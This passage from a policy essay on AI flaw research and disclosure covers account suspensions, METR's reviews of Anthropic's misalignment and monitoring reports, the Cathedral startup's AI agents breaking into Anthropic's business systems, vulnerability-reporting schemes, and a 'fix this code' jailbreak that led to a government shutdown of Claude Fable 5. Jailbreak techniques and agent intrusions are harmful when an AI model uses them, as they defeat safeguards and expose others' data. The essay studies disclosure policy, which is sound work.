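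Volkswagen had a serious argument. Thieves might have used the paper, and drivers could not simply download a patch for a chip in a key. The judge also thought the academics had probably worked from software of doubtful origin, and they had declined Volkswagen's request for a version without the secret algorithm. The academics had planned to wait about nine months between their warning and the conference, roughly three times Project Zero's usual period, but this did not give them a right to publish. A statutory deadline would help in such a case only if it limited injunctions as well as damages.

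A developer can also delay publication without going to court, by repeatedly asking for more time. In November 2026 the firm Alt Security described dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced by Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to other systems. It did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that fixes existed for the five flaws the firm had publicly identified, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, or the firm may have waited for them before publishing. Either way, a rule that delayed publication "until a fix is available" would keep the other flaws secret for as long as the vendors took to fix them.

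### Warnings and suspensions

A hosted model can be tested only through an account, so its developer can end a study by suspending the researcher, without suing anyone. Even a warning may be enough, because it also puts the researcher's access for all other work at risk. OpenAI sent Marco Figueroa such a warning in 2024 over o1's hidden reasoning.

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in violation of its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing services. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard industry practice for measuring progress and improving safety. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and later that month the two companies published results of safety tests they had agreed to run on each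 other's models.

Anthropic may well have been right about the coding tools, but it alone decided which of OpenAI's uses counted as evaluation. OpenAI was large enough to get a public answer, while a doctoral student suspended on the same suspicion might get none. Nobody appears to have published a count of suspended researchers, and those who need the developer's cooperation for their next study have a reason not to complain.

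A ban on all suspensions would go too far, because the developer may need to stop someone who is copying its model. A statute could instead let the developer limit a registered account to the query rate in its research plan while an independent reviewer examines the evidence. Suppose a researcher has registered 20,000 queries at 2,000 a day. She could finish in ten days, but someone copying the model who wanted a million answers from that account would need 500 days. The developer could still close the account immediately if it had evidence of a false identity or of harm to others.

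### Changing the model before the test

With detailed notice, the developer also learns what to fix before the test begins. If it fixes the flaw for everyone, users benefit, but the study can no longer measure how exposed they were. It would be worse if the developer gave a more cautious version of the model only to the researcher, who would then publish a reassuring failure rate for a model nobody else was using.

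There appears to be no public case of a developer doing this to a registered tester. But the public does not always get the same version of a model that people evaluate. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation to the ranking site LMArena, and released a different version to the public. Meta had described the submitted version as experimental and was seeking a good ranking rather than hiding a flaw, but people who saw the ranking could easily have thought it applied to the released model.

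A researcher can guard against a special version by asking a colleague to send some of the same prompts from an ordinary account in his own name. She can also keep her prompts secret until the test is over and still give the developer a dated record of her plan. She would run the plan through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a document into a short fingerprint, and put the fingerprint in her notice. Nobody can feasibly write a different document with the same fingerprint. After the test she would reveal the plan, and anyone could check that its fingerprint matched the one in the notice.

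The plan should contain some random text, since the developer could otherwise guess likely prompts and test each guess against the fingerprint. The rule would also have to allow only one plan per study. Otherwise, a copyist could file the fingerprints of a dozen plans and reveal whichever best fitted his queries.

### What an invited reviewer can tell the public

Developers often ask for confidentiality in return for access that outsiders don't have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has worked for Anthropic under several versions of such terms. In October 2026 it published a review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's reviewers read the internal report, while the public could read only a redacted version.

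In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They considered the risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

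Readers of the public report would therefore have viewed the monitoring too favorably, and they needed someone with access to the internal version to correct that view. They still couldn't check the correction because they couldn't see the examples.

An unused veto may still influence reviewers who hope to be invited again. However, METR doesn't seem to have been very timid. In May 2026, it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and called the evidence inadequate, although it agreed with the conclusion on other grounds (METR, 2026). Among other things, it pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

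The terms have since become less restrictive. A Japanese news report describes an arrangement, announced on October 15, that gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, with no Anthropic veto over the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

Anthropic can still remove non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended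 on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The right to disclose redactions is a good model for a confidentiality clause. Under it, the developer can protect a trade secret but can't present a heavily edited report as complete. The reviewer can still disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for instance, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

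These rights still come from Anthropic. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the company can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's published criticism is some evidence that it is independent. Better contract wording can't make METR's authority irrevocable if the developer is free to end the contract, but a statute could make a reviewer's right to publish permanent once she has seen the evidence.

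### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. The dispute that followed concerned the same conditions that safe harbors for AI flaw research use, although the agents did not test a model's behavior. Cathedral already had a general invitation because it was working under Anthropic's program for outside security testing.

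By Cathedral's account, the agents gained access within 12 hours by exploiting third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, in line with best practice in security research, and reported its findings through the program. It also notified the makers of the software and did not name them publicly. In its draft report, Cathedral called the intrusion a wake-up call for American companies.

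Anthropic agrees that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It says that Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, and that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the third-party tools. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

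The two companies disagree most about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses it of not fully following the program's rules and of not disclosing everything it did in Anthropic's systems, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic also thinks Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His assessment supports the value of the findings but doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) treats neither company's account as settled.

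Both companies had commercial reasons to describe the intrusion as they did. Cathedral sells security tools and had federal contracts, so it benefited if the intrusion looked alarming. Anthropic was about three weeks from listing its shares, which gave it a reason to make the intrusion look minor.

If Anthropic had the final say on good faith, as it did under its 2024 safe harbor, Cathedral could lose its protection because of Anthropic's accusation alone. There is no sign that Anthropic has sued, and the public accounts do not specify which rules it thinks Cathedral broke. But a smaller company without Cathedral's $160 million in funding might have withdrawn its report if accused. If Cathedral had the final say, an intruder could read whatever it liked and call that the minimum.

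An independent reviewer could settle much of this by comparing Anthropic's logs with Cathedral's report. Deliberately hiding part of an intrusion would be a good reason to withdraw protection. Reading more than was necessary might be another, although AI agents can open many files before a person looks at any of them. A fair rule would require Anthropic to identify the breach and provide the evidence, and Cathedral to preserve its own records.

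### Why developers want notice

Developers have good reasons to want notice. One is that an unannounced test can look like an attack. After Cathedral's test, Anthropic closed the access routes, informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed fixes. Some of that work was useful regardless of who had got in. But a security team that cannot tell a tester from a criminal may spend days searching for stolen data and other intruders, leaving less time for a real attack. If the developer knows which accounts a tester will use and when, it can identify her quickly.

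A company may have good reason to want notice of a test, but the notice doesn't have to describe the method or reach everyone on the security team. Companies that test their own defenses often tell only a few managers, because they also want to learn whether the team will detect the test. The case for notice doesn't justify requiring permission to send forbidden prompts through an ordinary account, since a few thousand prompts won't endanger the service. Permission makes more sense when a test could shut down a system or expose other people's data, because the company may need to choose a safe time and have staff ready to intervene.

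Developers also worry that early publication will hurt users by giving attackers a method before there is any defense. That supports a duty to report a flaw and wait before publishing. But a developer can benefit from the wait without approving the test or knowing about it beforehand, as long as the researcher reports the flaw once it is found.

AI developers also find flaws in other companies' products. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's window for disclosing such flaws from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical vulnerabilities, and to 45 for all others. Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide* says the change applies to vulnerabilities Anthropic reports to others from January 1, 2027, and does not cover those that outsiders report to Anthropic. A company that sets disclosure deadlines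 for other vendors is in a weak position to argue that outsiders should need its consent to publish.

Prior notice helps researchers most by letting a developer exempt them from automatic bans. But somebody at the company has to act on the notice, so a law that required researchers to register could also require developers to record the exemption within a few days.

If notice alone were enough for an exemption, a developer could reasonably object that anyone could avoid enforcement by filling in a form. Whether notice should be enough depends on what the researcher is asking for. If she wants only to keep an ordinary account, with the usual safeguards and query limits, it should be, because the exemption gives someone trying to copy the model little that he could not get as a customer.

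Access beyond what customers get would be valuable to a copyist or an attacker as well as a researcher. Anthropic lets vetted security professionals test its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, and Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that it is expanding the program. Developers can reasonably require permission for that kind of access, and for access to private weights, which even an honest tester could leak by mistake. But a researcher who is refused should still be able to test the public version of the model after giving notice.

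## Who should receive the report?

A researcher who has tested a public model without the developer's permission still has to decide whom to tell about the result. Existing laws differ on this. Under Section 1201, telling the copyright owner counts in a researcher's favor, while Belgium requires notice to its cybersecurity authority as well. Whoever receives the report learns about the flaw before the public does and may be able to delay publication or exploit the flaw.

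| Recipient | Who can block research | Who could misuse a report | Who answers for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | The developer, by closing accounts or threatening to sue | The developer, by hiding the flaw | Nobody, unless the finder publishes |
| An independent coordinator | Still the developer, which controls the accounts | Anyone who obtains a leaked copy | The coordinator, if it sets the publication date |
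| A regulator that vets researchers | The regulator, by refusing an application | The developer, if it learns the research plan early | The regulator, usually subject to review by a court |
| A security arm of the state | The state, by restricting publication or banning the model | Intelligence agencies, by using the flaw to break into systems | Often nobody in public, because the decisions may be secret |

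Reporting a flaw only to the developer limits how many people know about it, and the developer is usually the only one who can fix it. This works well enough if the flaw affects one product and the finder is free to publish after a deadline. It works badly for a jailbreak that affects several companies' models, because a developer has little reason to warn its competitors.

### FLARE-AI

A researcher who wants to warn several developers has to fill in several forms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security coordinators and AI incident databases. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the paper did not know about the existing options, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper also found little evidence that developers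 share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI, presented in June 2026, is an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. It accepts any kind of flaw and begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next, so someone reporting an accidental bias can skip the questions about attackers. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory.

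When the reporter names a model, FLARE-AI lists possible recipients, including the model's developer and the relevant coordinators and incident databases. The reporter can choose among dozens of organizations, or download the report and send it herself. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy. The report is in a format that other organizations' software can read, and several of the organizations that helped design FLARE-AI have committed to connecting their own systems to it. Those consulted on the design include CERT/CC, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

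FLARE-AI has had little evaluation so far. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, and the designers fixed these problems. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured the results that would show whether FLARE-AI works, such as whether people report more flaws with it or developers sort or fix them faster.

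FLARE-AI delivers the report but, unlike the coordination center that Longpre and others proposed in 2025, does not set a disclosure period. If five developers receive a report of the same jailbreak and one asks for another three months, the reporter has to decide alone whether to wait. CERT/CC could set the date, as it already does for software, but it can decline cases and has far less experience with AI models.

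Wider distribution also makes leaks more likely. If each recipient had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a report (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among 20 recipients would be about 18 percent. PHP's patch got out early in this way. Leaking a report about a biased output does little harm, so wide distribution is worthwhile. For a jailbreak that helps people make weapons, it would be safer to send the prompt only to the affected developers and tell everyone else only that the jailbreak exists.

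### Regulators that vet researchers

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator, rather than the company, decides which researchers may obtain a platform's internal data. Researchers who study certain risks to society can apply to the regulator for data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Many of the largest platforms fall under Ireland's media regulator because the companies have their European headquarters there.

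The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed her funding, can keep the data secure and needs the data for the study. She must also commit to publishing the results free of charge. If the regulator approves her, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Its request must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides on the request.

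This procedure opened on October 29, 2025. The regulator has about 80 working days to decide on an application, so the first decisions were not due until around the end of February 2026. Any dispute with the platform would delay a decision further. It is unclear how many applications regulators have approved or refused since then, or how many have led to usable data.

There is better evidence about what happens when platforms handle access requests themselves, and it suggests that a legal right to access still needs outside enforcement. Article 40 also entitles researchers to data that is already public, which they get from the platform without a regulator's approval. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers.

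Article 40 does not cover most AI flaw research. It lets researchers obtain data about a platform but does not permit them to send forbidden prompts, and it applies to an AI model only if the model is part of a large enough platform or search engine. A similar rule for AI could have a regulator approve a study and order the developer to keep the researcher's account open. This would address account suspensions, which the notice laws leave to the developer. But 80 working days is 16 weeks, long enough for a developer to replace the model. The affiliation rule would also exclude independent testers such as Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney suspended. Vetting by a regulator therefore suits special access or a guaranteed account better than ordinary testing.

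### China's 48 hours

In China, a company that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, under rules that took effect on September 1, 2021. The ministry encourages individual researchers to report too, but does not require it. Nobody may publish a vulnerability before the vendor has a fix without first consulting the vendor and the authorities. The rules also ban publishing tools made to exploit vulnerabilities and giving undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreign organizations or individuals, except the company that makes the product.

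A company has good reason to report to the ministry first, whatever the rules allow. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud privately reported the Log4Shell flaw to the American foundation that maintains the affected software. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, and the exception for a product's maker appears to permit it. The following month Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

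The main concern abroad is that the reports help Chinese hackers. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares its reports with other bodies. They found that the recipients include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency that also conducts hacking operations. That agency could learn of a vulnerability days or months before there is a patch.

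The study shows that intelligence officers can get the reports, but not that they have used one. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* had already linked a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown vulnerabilities to the first full year of the rules. The timing fits, but the hackers might have become more capable anyway, and Microsoft could not see which vulnerabilities Chinese companies had reported.

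Laws that require companies to report vulnerabilities to their government have also affected cooperation with foreign companies. In 2025 hackers linked to China attacked servers running Microsoft's SharePoint software, and Microsoft investigated whether a member of its early-warning program for security companies had leaked the details. That August it stopped giving sample attack code in advance to members in countries with such laws. Even if no member had leaked anything, Microsoft could no longer be confident that details shared with a Chinese company would not also reach the Chinese government. The House amendment that would bar some defense contractors from giving early warnings to entities in countries of concern reflects a similar suspicion. As a result, developers in the United States and China may learn late about jailbreaks that affect all of them.

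### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also makes companies report to public bodies, but its requirements are much lighter. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers that learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product have had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Unlike the Chinese rules, the act doesn't require reports of vulnerabilities that nobody is exploiting, and it doesn't stop researchers from publishing or telling people abroad.

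In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of security specialists warned that governments that received the reports could use the collection of unpatched vulnerabilities for intelligence or surveillance, and that hackers would try to steal it. The act limits these dangers by covering only vulnerabilities that some attacker already has, and the national team can delay passing a report to other countries for security reasons. But a vulnerability that one group is exploiting could be new to everyone else, so a report might still give an intelligence agency an attack method it did not have.

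The duty falls on manufacturers, so a researcher who reports only to the company does not break it. But if the company finds signs of an attack, her confidential report could reach a public body within a day.

### Gold Eagle

The United States set up its own central recipient in 2026, on a voluntary basis. An executive order of June 2 required the Treasury to work with the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and other officials to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. On July 14 the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse's launch under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. Its aims include using advanced AI models to find flaws faster and avoiding duplicate scans.

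Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes three groups that the order expects to take part. AI companies or their customers would test software, software companies would write patches, and operators of critical infrastructure would install them. The announcement did not name the participants or explain how they would choose what to test. It also did not specify how long they would keep a finding among themselves or whether a software company could tell its other customers about a flaw in the meantime.

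Without a publication date, an outside researcher cannot tell whether reporting to Gold Eagle would delay disclosure by a month or indefinitely. The NSA's involvement also raises the question critics ask about China, which is whether the government will use reported vulnerabilities for spying. The agency spies on foreign computer systems as well as helping to protect American ones. The United States has a process for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it for intelligence work, but the announcement doesn't explain how that process would apply to Gold Eagle's reports. Participation is voluntary, however, and there is no sign that Gold Eagle restricts what researchers can publish.

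A month before the clearinghouse launched, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) predicted that it would sort reports about jailbreaks and other threats to AI models. The launch announcement instead describes vulnerabilities in software and networks, and it presents AI as a tool for finding flaws rather than as a product that has them.

The table shows which reports each scheme would probably accept. It leaves out Article 40, which doesn't collect flaw reports.

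| Scheme | Bug in an AI company's software | Jailbreak | Biased output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China's 2021 rules | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, if the product is covered and attackers are exploiting the bug | Only if it counts as an exploited vulnerability in a covered product | No |
| Gold Eagle | Yes | Not mentioned at launch | No |

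Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak therefore still has no obvious place in the US government to report it. In June 2026, before Gold Eagle existed, a chief executive relayed such a report to officials by phone.

### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. The same day, it gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organizations tested Fable's safeguards alongside the company's staff for thousands of hours before the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had also told the government about the planned release several times and the government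 had not objected.

Amazon's researchers then found the "fix this code" technique. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a scheduled call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives this account and adds that Jassy was worried about every developer's most advanced models. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

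On Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. The directive required a license before any foreign person in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

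Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Who heard first?

Amazon probably told Anthropic before it told the government, but the public evidence is weak. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and place this before Jassy's call, but give no date. Three days before their report, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. If Amazon began testing only after the release, Anthropic had at most two days' notice before officials knew.

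Other reports complicate the order of events. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wired reporter's source as saying that Jassy first tried to phone Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called Bessent when Amodei did not pick up. The same reporter's White House source puts the call on Friday, not Thursday. A failed call between chief executives would not rule out an earlier report from one technical team to another.

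It is also uncertain whose idea the test was. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, repeats a Politico claim that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was partly working for the government and would naturally have reported back to it. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Accounts also differ on whose document it was: an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026) calls it the White House's report, while Kahn attributes it to Amazon. At a later House hearing, a Commerce Department official would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report about Jassy, according to S&P Global.

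### Three accounts of the finding

The government says it acted reluctantly. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An official said other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

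Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A source at the company told Axios that the 90-minute warning came in a call at 1 p.m., but an official described hours of talks beginning early that day. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute.

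Katie Moussouris read the paper at Anthropic's request and says she was not paid. In her account for Luta Security, the researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable would not review the code for security problems but would fix it. Moussouris doesn't consider this a jailbreak, because defenders need a model that can repair code and test the repair. She co-wrote the international standards on handling vulnerabilities, so she is well qualified to judge, but Anthropic chose her and few other outsiders could check her reading of the paper.

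The government was not persuaded. Kahn cites an Axios report that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made matters worse. That objection is irrelevant to whether she described the paper correctly. But a developer that picks its own reviewer during a dispute gives officials an easy reason to ignore the result, which is a reason to agree on reviewers beforehand.

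Anthropic reported that in later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, which supports its account and hers. The government's best reply is that a small breach can reveal a weakness that someone could exploit further. No public evidence, including the paper, shows that anyone used the technique to reach Mythos's more dangerous abilities.

### What the new classifier changed

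Anthropic got the controls lifted after it trained, with the government's help, a classifier that blocks over 99 percent of attempts at the technique. The company has not said how many more harmless coding requests the classifier now blocks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model more restricted in coding after its return, and that it refused basic biology questions. The biology complaints may have another cause, since Fable already had safeguards on that subject.

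When the classifier blocks a request, the user is told and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was among the models that had matched Fable in Anthropic's tests, so an attacker lost little. But some programmers who had done nothing wrong got answers from a weaker model.

Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's AI testing center, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had treated safeguards that its own specialists thought highly of as a reason to shut the model down.

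### A recipient that can ban the model

A researcher who reports a flaw to a developer risks a lawsuit or a closed account. Reporting it to a body that can ban the model risks a response much larger than the finding deserves. Amazon's researchers had found a narrow technique, and within about a day of Jassy's call, a model available to hundreds of millions of people was withdrawn. Someone who wants a flaw fixed but not the model withdrawn now has a reason not to report it to the government.

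A ban also interrupts research. For 18 days independent researchers had no public version of Fable to test, although CAISI could examine its safeguards. According to reports that thezvi collected, Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, although its AI Security Institute had helped test the model. Foreign researchers would have lost access even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans.

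Competitors may have the opposite incentive and report too readily. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from the shutdown, but a company without such a stake could gain customers by alarming officials about a rival's model. The names of the other companies that called the government, and what they told it, are not public. A policy researcher quoted by Nolan warned that the order could also discourage developers from being open with the government about their models.

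Export controls can also affect the reports themselves. Moussouris recalls that in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among several dozen countries, added "intrusion software" to its list in language so broad that it covered vulnerability disclosure. She helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work, which took years. Until then, the rule could have unintentionally made it risky to tell someone abroad about a flaw, as China's rules do deliberately.

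There is still a good case for telling the government about the most dangerous jailbreaks. Developers have a commercial reason to play down a finding, and officials may know about an attack that the developer doesn't. The source who accused Anthropic of overconfidence described a real danger, though with a poor example. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for testing.

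One case also can't show how officials would treat an ordinary report. The government and Anthropic were already fighting over military use of the company's models, and Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the NSA had pushed for emergency controls before Fable's release. A doctoral student's email would probably not have reached the Treasury secretary, let alone led to a shutdown the next day.

But the route that the finding took would be a poor one in any case. It went from technical staff to a chief executive and then to a cabinet member, and each step made it easier to lose the detail that mattered most, which was whether other models could do the same thing. A written report to a technical body would have been more likely to preserve it. (The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale asks about this first.)

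The order also came without findings that the public could check. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). Senators later warned in a letter quoted by CyberScoop that even a justified intervention can do harm if its standards are opaque or unpredictable.

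A statute could separate the office that receives reports from the officials who can ban a model. CAISI, for example, could test a reported jailbreak, compare the model with others on the market and send written findings to the developer and those officials. In an emergency, the officials could act before CAISI finished testing, but their order would lapse after perhaps a week unless the findings supported it. Under such a statute, Fable would have been offline for days in June 2026 while CAISI examined its original safeguards, and the government would have needed evidence to keep it offline longer.
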